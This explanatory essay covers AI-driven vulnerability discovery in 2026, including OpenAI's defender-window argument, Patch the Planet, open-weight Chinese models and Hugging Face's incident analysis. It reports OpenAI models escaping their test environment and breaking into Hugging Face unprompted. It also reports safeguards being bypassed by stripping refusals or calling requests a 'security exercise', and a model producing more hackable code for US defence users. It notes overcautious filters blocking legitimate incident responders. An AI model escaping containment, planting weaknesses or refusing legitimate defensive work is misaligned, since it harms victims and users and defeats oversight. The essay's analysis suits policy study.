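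The published number is usually the CVSS base score, which doesn't depend on whether anyone has written an exploit. The Brotli flaw's base score was the same on 22 October, when the public demonstration failed against a standard copy of Node.js, and a week later, when attackers were trying to exploit the flaw. CVSS includes optional adjustments for known attacks and for an organisation's own systems, but news reports normally leave them out.

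The verbal labels are no more reliable. GitHub and Node.js labelled the Brotli flaw differently, and even people within a single project can disagree. Another flaw in the same Node.js release let an attacker get round a check on a server's identity. The Hacker News points out that the project rated it High, although its developers called it low-severity and hard to exploit in a note attached to the fix.

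A different measure, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), estimates the chance that someone will try to exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. Previdian lists the Brotli flaw at 88 per cent, but that figure appears beside a record of attempts that had already happened, so it came too late to serve as a warning. Like CVSS, EPSS doesn't measure whether a particular website is exposed.

For the owner of an ordinary website, the out-of-memory flaw in PHP was probably the most urgent of the three, since the default settings of mod_php were enough for an attack. The Brotli flaw was in more kinds of software, and finding every copy was harder, but an attack only worked on a program that would decompress the harmful data. Java4Shell mattered most to companies that run large Java products on the affected processors. Calif cites a figure that 90 per cent of Fortune 500 companies use Java,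 but this counts companies that use it anywhere and doesn't show how many of their servers an attacker could have taken over.

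## The case that defenders can find the flaws first

OpenAI argues that defenders can find the next flaw first if they act quickly. The company's president, Greg Brockman, made this case in *The Defender's Window*, an essay published in August 2026 after an accident at OpenAI. The company had been testing how well its models could hack, with their safeguards reduced, when the models escaped their isolated environment. They broke into OpenAI's research systems and then into Hugging Face, using previously unknown flaws and leaked login details. That October, OpenAI acknowledged in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face.

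Brockman expected ordinary attackers to have similar abilities within months. He was still hopeful, because defenders were getting the strongest models before most attackers did. Many of the flaws those models find have been in old code for years, so if defenders repair them now, attackers will find fewer when their own models catch up. Brockman doesn't say outright that the supply of old flaws is finite, but his argument depends on this. He also thinks the advantage could last. OpenAI is training models to write more secure code, and its models are good enough at mathematics to help prove that a program has certain security properties, which has mostly been too laborious for people.

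The company's later statements were more guarded. In its August open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, OpenAI wrote of a "limited window", and by October it called the advantage "potentially temporary".

### What the argument depends on

The head start has to last long enough for developers to fix a flaw and site owners to install the fix. Brockman said open-weight models were "only a few months behind the frontier", and he expected another strong one by the end of August. PHP's developers took 71 days from the first report to produce a fix. A 90-day lead would have left 19 days for every site owner to install it.

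Defenders also have to be able to deplete the supply of flaws, and so far the searches show no sign of it running low. In June, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber produced 24 exploits for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most web servers. A July study with GPT-5.6 Sol produced 166, and in November GPT-6 Cyber produced 948. The last two figures come from the same test set-up, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). TechSpot (2026) reports that the number of catalogued flaws fixed in each new Linux version has risen from about 500 to nearly 2,000. Programmers also keep adding new flaws. Three of five flaws that OpenAI found in Chrome's JavaScript engine had been there only a few days.

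OpenAI can be right even if the supply of flaws never runs out, because defenders only need to remove the flaws that attackers' models can find. If a weaker model mostly finds a subset of what a stronger one finds, the jump from 166 to 948 is good news, because defenders are now repairing flaws that a model only as strong as July's would probably have missed.

Some evidence suggests that different searchers find the same flaws. In the spring, OpenAI's staff found a flaw in Firefox, and Mozilla, the browser's maker, repaired it two days before the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin. OpenAI says the repair led five of the six teams entered to attack Firefox to withdraw. Presumably several of them had been relying on the same flaw. However, a strong model can miss what another search finds. Anthropic's Claude Mythos had scanned PHP's code before the August reports, but the scan did not make the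 full danger clear.

Finally, defenders must repair the flaws they find, and this is probably the weakest point in the argument. Suppose an attacker's model could find 100 flaws in some set of programs, and defenders find 90 of them but repair only a third of those 90. The attacker still has 70 to choose from. Finding all 100 and repairing a third would leave about 67, whereas repairing all 90 would leave only 10. The numbers are invented, but they show why a better search achieves little if repair is slow. OpenAI acknowledged in *Daybreak* (2026), the June announcement of its wider security programme, that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to patching them.

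### How Patch the Planet works

Patch the Planet is OpenAI's attempt to deal with that bottleneck in open-source software. A project's maintainers apply to join. In an initial conversation, they explain what earlier audits covered, which parts of the code have had little attention and how they want to receive reports. An engineer from Trail of Bits then spends a week on the project.

The engineer sets the models a goal and lets them search in several ways. They can feed a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and watch for failures, a technique called fuzzing. They can take old entries from the CVE catalogue and look for similar mistakes elsewhere. Or they can run two programs that are supposed to do the same job and investigate any difference in behaviour. Setting up such tests used to take much of a specialist's time. GPT-5.5-Cyber built a fuzzing laboratory for one heavily reviewed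 library in less than a day. Trail of Bits estimated that the same work would have taken one of its experts two to three weeks.

Other AI agents then discard duplicates and likely false alarms. An engineer reproduces each remaining finding, checks it against the project's account of which attacks it is meant to withstand, and corrects the severity rating, because models without specific guidance tend to rate everything as critical. If the flaw is confirmed, the engineers write a patch and tests in the style the maintainers prefer and submit them through the project's usual channels. The maintainers decide whether to accept the patch and when to publish.

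PHP didn't follow this pattern closely, since Calif did the search and PHP's own developers wrote the fix.

### Results from June to November

The programme's first sprint lasted five days. Trail of Bits reported that maintainers had already merged 37 of the proposed code changes (pull requests) into their projects and closed 19 of the filed issues with a fix. By early November the programme's Trail of Bits tally was far larger:

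| | First week, June 2026 | Early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Projects** | 19 | 72 |
| **Issues reported** | 51 (public only) | 2,055 |
| **Patches written** | 64 (public only) | 679 |
| **Patches merged** | 37 | 472 |

The columns aren't strictly comparable, because the June figures leave out security reports made in private, which is how many projects take them. Some of the June patches added features or improved tests rather than fixing flaws, and Trail of Bits thought these might be its best contributions. The November tally doesn't separate dangerous flaws from minor ones.

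Still, the November figures suggest that most of the delay comes before maintainers see a patch. Maintainers had accepted about 70 per cent of the patches engineers wrote, but 1,376 issues, two thirds of the total, had no patch, and only 23 per cent of all issues had a merged fix. Some of the backlog must be recent, and will shrink. But the programme had been running for over four months by then, longer than the head start Brockman described if "a few months" means three.

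Individual projects can fix flaws much faster. The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python package for web connections, wrote and merged eight fixes within hours of a private report. These flaws were evidently easier to repair than PHP's.

### The burden on maintainers

The same models have made more work for many of the people they are supposed to help. One maintainer quoted by the programme complained of "countless people running AI audits" and reporting every trivial fault. Another said that AI-written reports were usually right that a bug existed but almost always wrong about whether it mattered for security. This is a burden because many projects rely on only a few developers. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard which found that in 94 per cent of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers had written more than 90 per cent of the code added in a year.

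The programme's organisers reply that its engineers do the sorting, so maintainers receive a few accurate reports with patches attached. Participants mostly agree. One said the reports were better than any others they had received that year. Trail of Bits chose these quotations for its own site, so they can't show how a typical maintainer feels, but they are specific enough to count as some evidence.

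Trail of Bits recommends that projects outside the programme use AI to detect duplicates and write down which kinds of attack they try to prevent. In one cryptography project, such documentation greatly reduced false alarms.

A careful reviewer can spare a maintainer from reading bad reports, but every valid report still needs someone to approve a change and deal with its consequences. One satisfied participant now has hundreds of usable bug reports, and another said it would take a while to get through them all.

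### Who gets the strongest models

OpenAI tries to preserve defenders' head start by restricting its most capable security models. In April, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) set out the principle that access should grow with trust and safeguards. The Trusted Access for Cyber scheme began with a general model that refused fewer requests from approved defenders. Specialised models such as GPT-5.5-Cyber required stricter user checks, monitoring, and limits on what users could do.

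By November, Daybreak had two levels. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as reviewing code and investigating break-ins. Daybreak Red covers simulated attacks and exploit development, and at first only a few of its customers could use GPT-6 Cyber, according to Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*. OpenAI rates that model's hacking ability as Critical under its safety framework, a step above its predecessor's High rating. Anthropic and Google also give vetted defenders abilities that their public models may block.

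But a list of trusted defenders leaves out most of the people who need protection. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were getting frequent refusals from leading models. A hospital or water company may have nobody who could use a specialised model even with permission. OpenAI plans to reach such places through security companies, which use the models on their customers' behalf. That extends the protection, but TechInformed points out that it also leaves more of the oversight to those companies.

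It isn't clear how much the restrictions contributed to the autumn's finds. Calif said it used only generally available models on PHP, and Brockman used ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol to check his personal website. The model found 13 weaknesses in about 15 minutes, many of them settings he wouldn't have known how to correct, and spent the next hour fixing them. If public models can do this much, restricting the specialised ones withholds only their additional capability. That may be small for finding flaws, though it may be large for writing exploits, which is what the Red level is for.

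### What OpenAI added in November

In the first week of November, OpenAI raised the top reward in its bug bounty, the scheme that pays outsiders who report flaws in its systems, to as much as $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). On 2 November it also announced a security sprint in which researchers from another firm, Cathedral, would use OpenAI's models to attack OpenAI's defences. Both measures protect OpenAI. That matters to the web because a thief who got into OpenAI might take unreleased models or details of unrepaired flaws, but neither measure repairs shared software.

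OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November, describes an automated pipeline that finds and patches flaws. Scout agents search the code for suspicious places, and analyst agents examine them. Later stages confirm each flaw, test whether an attacker could exploit it and write a patch. A single run on Linux found the 948 exploitable flaws mentioned above and produced a patch for each, for $1.2 million in model use. That is about $1,270 per flaw, including the cost of unsuccessful searches.

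Individually, these flaws are less dangerous than the PHP ones because an attacker must already have an ordinary account on a machine to take full control of it. Shao reports that 588 of them were previously unknown. *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that about a third were already under public discussion, so defenders could not keep those secret.

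That article's title is also an overstatement. OpenAI's pipeline wrote 948 patches, but maintainers still have to accept them and users still have to install them. If the patches are good, the pipeline addresses the stage at which two thirds of Patch the Planet's issues were waiting, and it could matter more than any improvement in the search for flaws.

### OpenAI's commercial interest

OpenAI sells the remedy it recommends. Brockman's essay advises companies to give their security teams an AI agent at once and names OpenAI's products, though he adds that competitors' tools would also work. Shao describes GPT-6 Cyber as OpenAI's fourth security model of the year and reports the research firm Gartner's forecast that spending on AI security would nearly double in 2026, to $51.3 billion. In August OpenAI hired a chief revenue officer from the security software business. Maintainers who join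 Patch the Planet get six months of ChatGPT Pro, which is useful to them and good marketing for OpenAI.

People with less to gain than OpenAI also see the need as urgent, including the many security researchers who worry about attackers' use of AI, though warning that time is running out is a familiar sales tactic. Brockman's admission that OpenAI had underestimated its own models was also unflattering to the company. OpenAI's commercial interest is a better reason to doubt its choice of figures than their accuracy. It tends to lead with the numbers of flaws found and patches written, but the number of repaired machines matters most and is much harder to obtain.

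The argument also favours building stronger models. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who called the need for defensive systems the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, but also warned against using that need as an excuse for recklessness. Stronger models do lengthen the defenders' lead for a while. If open-weight models keep following a few months behind, attackers will soon have stronger models too.

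### Did defenders find the PHP flaw first?

PHP is OpenAI's best example of the window, and the known dates are consistent with it. Calif and OpenAI reported the out-of-memory flaw on 11 August, 67 days before the earliest known attempt to exploit either PHP flaw. But an attacker may have found it earlier, since anyone could have read the faulty code for over a decade.

A single piece of evidence could refute the claim, such as an attack in network traffic recorded before August or an exploit among files seized from a criminal group. No evidence could prove it as conclusively. The best support would come from hosting companies and security firms that keep old traffic and can search it for signs of the attack, now that they know what to look for. If they searched carefully and found nothing, that would be much stronger evidence than a lack of complaints. Ordinary server logs are little help,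 since they seldom include the full contents of a request and owners often delete them after a few weeks. Someone who found the flaw and saved it for later would have left no trace on any server.

The absence of known attacks is therefore stronger evidence against some kinds of attacker than others. Suppose we start with a 20 per cent chance that an attacker was using the flaw before August. If such attacks had a 90 per cent chance of being detected, hearing of none should lower that estimate to about 2 per cent, but if they had only a 10 per cent chance, it should fall to about 18 per cent. (With a starting probability *p* and a chance *d* of detection, the new estimate is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).) A criminal gang attacking thousands of sites is close to the first case, because it would have left many damaged servers and angry owners. An intelligence agency that used the flaw twice a year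 on chosen targets is close to the second.

The 20 per cent is a guess, and it could be too low or too high. Well-funded agencies have had many years to study PHP. But the exploit was, by Wiz's account, very hard to build without AI, and PHP's own developers had never managed it. Defenders therefore very likely found the flaw before any criminals who would have used it widely, but it is rather less certain that they found it before every government.

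## The case that an attacker with a Chinese open model finds the next one

OpenAI's argument assumes that most attackers don't yet have strong AI. Since well before October, many people have argued that this is about to change, or already has, and that whoever finds the next serious flaw may keep it secret and use it to attack. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos but gave it only to selected defenders. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, said it "would be an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model. Zvi Mowshowitz expected attackers with Mythos to have "a cornucopia of zero-day exploits" covering almost every program in use. Anthropic predicted that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". Lambert (2026) collected these remarks in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* to ask whether people had exaggerated the danger.

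By June, Uren (2026) considered the debate about restricting Mythos moot because freely available models had caught up. He was commenting on a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. In August, concern focused on GLM-5.3, a new model from the Chinese company Z.ai. ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a repost of a WIRED article, warned of trouble if "criminals and other bad actors" used it.

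The argument has four parts:

1. AI has made it cheap to search for flaws.
2. Open-weight models reach the abilities of frontier models within months.
3. The maker of an open-weight model can't watch or cut off the people who run copies of it, and anyone can train away its refusals.
4. An attacker who finds a flaw doesn't report it, so defenders may hear of it only after an attack.

### Cheap searches and models that catch up

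Calif spent less than $200 on AI to find and exploit the Java flaw. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) puts the cost of a successful attack on a Firefox release at about $1,000. The team, from the research organisation Epoch AI, used GLM-5.3 and set up the tests to imitate an unsophisticated hacker.

However, the $1,000 covers only the last stage. The team spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, including preliminary tests and a realistic copy of the browser's environment. It spent about the same amount on Chrome without success. Searching is cheap for someone who already has a working set-up, but a first attempt on a new target can still cost around $100,000. Attackers can copy set-ups from one another, though, so this obstacle will probably shrink.

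The claim that open-weight models soon catch up has mostly been right so far. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* notes that other companies released open-weight models with hacking abilities in the months after OpenAI restricted some of its own models to trusted defenders. Scott Alexander wrote in *Open Questions On Open Weights* that the industry expected open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 rivalled leading American models at working by itself and cost roughly half as much to run.

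Attackers may not need to wait for a better model. According to an essay on Schneier on Security, smaller and cheaper open models can equal frontier models if they have a good "harness", the software that controls what an AI agent's model sees and can do. But defenders can build good harnesses too, as OpenAI did with its Linux pipeline, which has separate scouts and analysts. A good harness is therefore more likely to help attackers catch up with the previous frontier model than with a well-organised team using the current one.

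Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, used to be more doubtful. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* he argued that open-weight models kept up with closed ones on well-known tests but were less reliable as agents in unfamiliar situations. Finding a flaw in old, peculiar code like PHP's is that kind of situation.

### Safeguards on a model anyone can download

Most proposals for keeping AI away from attackers assume that a company controls access to the model. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* argues that nearly all of the defences Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes in an essay fail for open models, because "bad actors have access by default". In *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, Hall likewise sees the popularity of Chinese open-weight models as exposing the limits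 of safeguards that depend on the developer.

The maker can still delay publishing the weights. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it gave access only to selected security partners, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But by early autumn anyone could download the weights. The delay gave those partners a few weeks, less time than PHP's developers needed for their fix.

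Refusals can disappear even faster. Those in GLM-5.3-flash, the version jyn tested, lasted about a week. Ament and colleagues rented access to GLM-5.3 from companies that host it, including Z.ai, and didn't have to remove any refusals. They described the work as a security exercise and met no refusal or intervention from any of the companies. They wrote that a real attacker would have behaved the same way, apart from that description.

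This result makes it less reassuring that many criminals would need a hosting company to run the largest models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which fill 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each, so running it takes at least a server full of expensive AI chips. Few criminal gangs own one. A hosting company could watch for misuse and close accounts, but it won't stop many people if it accepts "security exercise" as an explanation. A more careful attacker can rent bare machines and run the model there, where the company renting them out doesn't see the requests.

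Moonshot said on 24 October that it had reduced the hacking abilities of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before publishing the weights (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, 2026). It measured how well the model could write working exploits and then deliberately made it worse at this. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) calls the company's account frank and unusual for a product launch, but adds that nobody outside the company could check the figures until it published the weights, which it promised to do by 4 November.

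In principle this protects better than a refusal, since an attacker has to teach the model a skill rather than just remove its refusals. How much better is uncertain, because writing an exploit draws on much the same skills as ordinary programming and debugging, which Moonshot wants to keep. Ament and colleagues noted that, on Moonshot's own early results, the new model might still be stronger than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work. The earlier Kimi K3 is also already public, and a well-funded group could improve it by letting it practise on security tasks, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. That would cost far more than removing refusals, so Moonshot's approach probably hinders criminals more than governments.

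People can get around the safeguards on closed models too. According to Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, a US government order took Anthropic models offline after a partner reported a way to bypass their safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was, and the models came back about eighteen days later. The newsletter argues that the hacking ability remained available and the order only stopped America from seeing how people used it. Still, Anthropic could switch its models off, whereas Z.ai can't switch off a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3, even if it discovers a serious mistake in its safeguards.

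### Attacks that used AI

The best-documented misuse involves a closed American model. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. In November 2025 it reported that attackers had also used Claude Code in an espionage campaign, trying to get into about thirty organisations and succeeding in a few cases. Anthropic said it was highly confident that these attackers worked for the Chinese state, while Parameter's *OpenAI warns new AI models could enable zero day exploits* describes that connection as possible.

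The evidence about which model the attackers used is strong in both cases, because Anthropic could read the requests on its own machines. The evidence about who employed them is weaker, because it depends on Anthropic's judgement and the company published little that outsiders could use to check it. Neither case involved a newly found flaw in software that much of the web uses. The spies relied mainly on existing hacking tools, which Claude operated for them at great speed.

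An attack on Taiwan's government comes closer to the scenario people fear. Axios reported in August that the security firm Dream found the attackers had used open-source AI agents. This is one company's finding, and it may not mean that the model itself was open. "Agent" often refers to the harness, and an open-source harness can direct either a closed American model or a downloaded Chinese one.

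A week after the fixes, Arghire (2026) reported in *China-Linked Hackers Exploit PHP2Shell to Root Firewalls* that hackers linked to China had combined PHP2Shell with another exploit, Fragnesia, to take full control of firewalls. In *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, Corvin (2026) counted 24 firewalls and targets in four countries. Two of the firewalls belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. The summaries of the attack mention no AI model. Even if the hackers used one, they were exploiting a flaw that defenders had already found and reported, so the attack is evidence about slow repair, but only weak evidence about who finds flaws first.

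The clearest example of AI using previously unknown flaws in a real break-in is still OpenAI's accident at Hugging Face in July, which involved closed American models.

There is no well-established public case of an attacker using a Chinese open-weight model to find a new flaw in the web's shared software, but such a case would be hard to detect. Anthropic caught people misusing its models by checking its own records, and nobody keeps such records for a copy of GLM-5.3 on a rented server. Investigators of an attack usually see what the intruder did to the victim's machines. They learn which model the intruder used only if the intruder carelessly left the tools behind. The known cases would therefore lean towards closed models even if attackers used open ones just as often.

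### Origin, openness and user

The phrase "Chinese open model" runs together where a company made the model, whether it published the weights, and who is using it. The known events mix these in almost every way:

| Event | Where the model was made | Weights | Who used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign reported in November 2025 | United States | Closed | A group Anthropic linked to the Chinese state |
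| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | United States | Closed | OpenAI, in a test that went wrong |
| Hugging Face's analysis of that break-in | China | Open | The American victim |
| Firefox tests, October 2026 | China | Open | Researchers, who reported what they found |

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) argued against treating AI as a simple contest between two countries, because in the Hugging Face affair an American model did the damage and a Chinese one helped to clear it up.

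Nearly all of the argument about attackers depends on the weights being public. If an American company published the weights of an equally capable model, criminals could download it just as easily, and its maker would have just as little control over it. The argument focuses on China mainly because Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models.

The US government can order an American company to withdraw a model, as it did with Anthropic, but it has no such power over Chinese companies like Moonshot or Z.ai. It would have to persuade Beijing to act, and Hall describes AI safety as a subject for talks between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping.

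A model could also contain a backdoor, a weakness that someone plants and uses later. The Bulletin accepts that this is a real risk with Chinese models. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reports a related result for Qwen3-Coder, a programming model from Alibaba. When testers said the program was for a US defence contractor, the model's code was 19 per cent more likely to be hackable. The same request for a Chinese organisation produced safer code. This might be deliberate, or the model might have picked up the pattern from its training text. Either way, the danger is to people who build software with the model, and it doesn't help an attacker who uses Qwen to search for flaws in PHP.

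How much an attacker gains from an open model probably depends most on who the attacker is. A large intelligence agency already employs skilled researchers and can train its own models or use closed ones through false accounts, so published weights are a convenience to it. A criminal group that keeps losing its accounts with American companies gains much more, because nobody can take the model away.

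### China's rule on reporting flaws

A Chinese regulation that took effect on 1 September 2021 requires companies that supply software or network equipment in China to report a flaw in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. It encourages independent researchers to report flaws to the ministry too, but doesn't require them to. In most cases nobody may publish a flaw before a fix is ready. The regulation also bans giving details of an unpublished flaw to a foreign organisation or person, unless they supply the affected product.

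This last restriction still allows a researcher in Shanghai to tell a foreign supplier about a flaw in its product. But the researcher would find it hard to join the kind of international early-warning group that OpenAI proposed after PHP2Shell, because most members of such a group are hosting and security companies.

The ministry has enforced the rule at least once. In November 2021 a researcher at Alibaba's cloud business told the Apache Software Foundation about a critical flaw in Log4j, a Java library that a huge number of programs use to keep records. Apache fixed the flaw, but the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry about it.

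People outside China fear that its spies read the reports before anyone has repaired the flaws. In 2022 Microsoft wrote that the rule probably helped to explain why hackers based in China were using more zero-days. In 2023 Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, writing for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, described how the ministry's reports reach bodies connected with the Ministry of State Security, which carries out espionage. This is good evidence that spies can get the reports, but weaker evidence of how often they use them, because it is very hard for an outsider to trace a flaw from a compulsory report to an attack.

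The advantage could be large. If a Chinese supplier covered by the rule had learned of PHP's out-of-memory flaw on 11 August, the day Calif and OpenAI reported it, the ministry would have known by 13 August, 69 days before PHP released the fixes.

The rule applies to people and companies, so it has little to do with where a model was made or whether its weights are public. A copy of GLM-5.3 running in Brazil doesn't send the flaws it finds to Beijing. A Chinese manufacturer has to report a flaw it finds in its own product, even if it used an American model to find it.

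A company that scans customers' code on its own servers may learn about flaws in other people's software. Z.ai launched such a service, OpenVuln, alongside GLM-5.3, and says the model has found more than 2,400 flaws, according to Axios. The two-day duty covers a supplier's own products, so it doesn't clearly extend to a customer's code. But much software contains the same open-source libraries, so a flaw found in a customer's code may also be in Z.ai's own products. Chinese law also gives the state other ways to demand a company's help. Customers who worry about this can download the weights and scan their code on their own machines, so the model's openness reduces the risk that comes with its origin.

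### The odds of losing one race

Attackers outside China have no duty to report flaws, and most would lose their advantage if they did. They can also find some flaws first without being better than defenders. If attackers carry out a tenth of all searches, and every search is equally likely to be the first to reach a given flaw, defenders have a 90 per cent chance of finding the next flaw first. But the chance that attackers find at least one of the next ten first is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. The one-tenth figure is invented, and real searches differ in quality and often turn up the same flaws. Even so, someone can consistently expect defenders to find the next PHP2Shell and attackers to find one within a few years.

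Lambert disputes how much harm would follow. In early autumn he wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached the level people had feared in Mythos, that its weights had been public for over a month, and that little had changed. He thought even a leak of Mythos itself would have left the world "more or less fine", though with more attacks. He called the opposing view a falsifiable prediction that was likely to fail. A rush of serious flaws followed, which some people named "Black October". On 30 October Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and that "fine" may have been the wrong word for the expensive and disruptive repairs ahead.

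His main reason is that an exploit is only one stage of an attack. The Firefox exploit, for example, works only on people who visit a website the attacker has prepared. This is a fair point about browsers but less reassuring about servers, because PHP2Shell needed no action from a victim.

The calm that Lambert described and the lack of known PHP attacks before August are both good evidence that there were no mass attacks, but weak evidence that no group was saving a flaw or using it on a few chosen targets.

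Some who warn about open models also compete with them. Lawfare repeats a claim from a source close to the Trump administration that leading AI companies or their allies lobby every three to five months for a ban on open-weight models. Anthropic's warnings therefore deserve some caution. But the Five Eyes agencies, which don't sell models, reached a similar conclusion.

A reader can accept the argument and still oppose a ban. In June, the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warned that the effort to keep models from bad actors could take money and political attention away from repairing the systems they attack. A ban would also do nothing about the copies of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded. Repairing a flaw protects against anyone who might find it, whichever model they use.

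## The case that open models also protect

PHP maintainers, hospitals and hosting companies can download GLM-5.3 as easily as criminals can, and supporters of open-weight models argue that defenders already depend on them. Technology companies made this case in Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July. The first 25 signatories included Microsoft, Meta, the French AI company Mistral and the security firm CrowdStrike. They accepted that a developer loses control of published weights and that altered copies are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models comparable in ability to the advanced AI that attackers use, and that open models let many separate teams look for flaws and repair them.

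Defenders often work with material they can't safely send to another company, such as passwords, customer records or a report of an unrepaired flaw. PHP's source code is public, so a maintainer can show it to a hosted model without revealing a secret. But the August reports about PHP were secret, and each AI company that receives such a report is another place it could leak from. A maintainer can avoid that risk by running an open model on their own machine.

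Nobody can switch off a downloaded copy either. The June 2026 government order required a licence before any foreign person could use Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers, including Americans (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Any security team that relied on Fable 5 lost access to it.

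Open-weight models are also available to people whom no American lab has approved to use its restricted security models. Some critics of Chinese AI see this as a gap in American policy. Two House committees have been investigating American companies' use of Chinese models. According to an aide quoted in a news report on Slashdot, they were also asking whether cyber defenders had to choose between "expensive or restricted U.S. models" and cheap Chinese ones.

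If more defenders search, they should find more flaws first. Suppose, as before, that attackers carry out one search in ten. If open models tripled defenders' searches and left attackers' searches unchanged, the attackers' share would fall to 1 in 28, or about 3.6 per cent. If attackers' searches tripled too, the share would stay at one in ten. The case for open models therefore depends on defenders gaining more from them than attackers do.

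### Hugging Face's investigation

The best-known example of an open model helping defenders comes from Hugging Face. After OpenAI's escaped models broke into its systems in July 2026, the company had a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. To be sure what the intruder had reached, staff needed to put the events in order, identify the login details it had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Reading the log at one minute per entry would have taken one person about 283 hours, or seven working weeks.

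Hugging Face's staff first gave the job to frontier models over the internet. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. These filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own servers. Hugging Face estimates that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that none of the stolen login details left its systems.

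Keeping the log private also mattered because Hugging Face didn't yet know whose models had attacked it. If it had sent the log to OpenAI for analysis, it would have handed the evidence to the company responsible.

Some coverage gave GLM-5.2 too much credit. The title of Shen's *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) suggests that the model stopped the attack. Hugging Face says that its AI-assisted monitoring raised the alarm, and that the company closed the entry point, removed the intruder and replaced the login details. It credits GLM-5.2 only with analysing the log. That was useful, but analysing a log takes a different skill from finding an unknown flaw in a program like PHP.

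The episode also doesn't show that every American model would have refused. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, in the newsletter The Batch, names the blocked models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face didn't say whether it had tried to use OpenAI's Trusted Access scheme, which already existed for approved defenders. But other defenders have had similar trouble. The opening letter of The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* describes it in the writer's own team, and Axios reported frequent refusals in August.

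People drew different lessons from the refusals. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, said that the guardrails had "impaired defensive security" and that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones handle. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, also quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose business is built around open models, as saying that they let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission". The company was still more moderate than Sacks. It wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and advised other defenders to have a suitable model tested and running before an attack.

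American labs could fix much of the refusal problem by vetting incident responders in advance and giving them accounts with fewer filters. Defenders would still have to send their data to the lab, though, and the lab or the government could still withdraw the model.

An open model helps only people who can run it. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) gives GLM-5.2's size as about 753 billion parameters, which take up some 377 gigabytes at half a byte each. One reader commented under Hugging Face's post that four of Nvidia's small Spark computers were enough to run it. A modest company could afford those, but it would struggle to buy them, set them up and learn to use them during a break-in. Boudier's *Be Ready Before the Attack* (2026) offers a guide to doing this beforehand. The organisations most likely to follow it are probably those that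 already install updates on time. Others will benefit only if a security company runs the model for them.

### The American debate over restrictions

Officials in the Trump administration discussed limits on Chinese models well before the break-in. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese labs to its Entity List, which restricts American exports to the organisations on it. The White House considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped both plans, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026).

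Kimi K3's arrival in July 2026 revived these ideas. The White House's science policy chief, Michael Kratsios, accused its maker, Moonshot AI, of distillation, which here meant covertly training its own models on American models' answers. As Uren records, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". Officials also discussed barring American cloud companies from doing business with the Chinese makers, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

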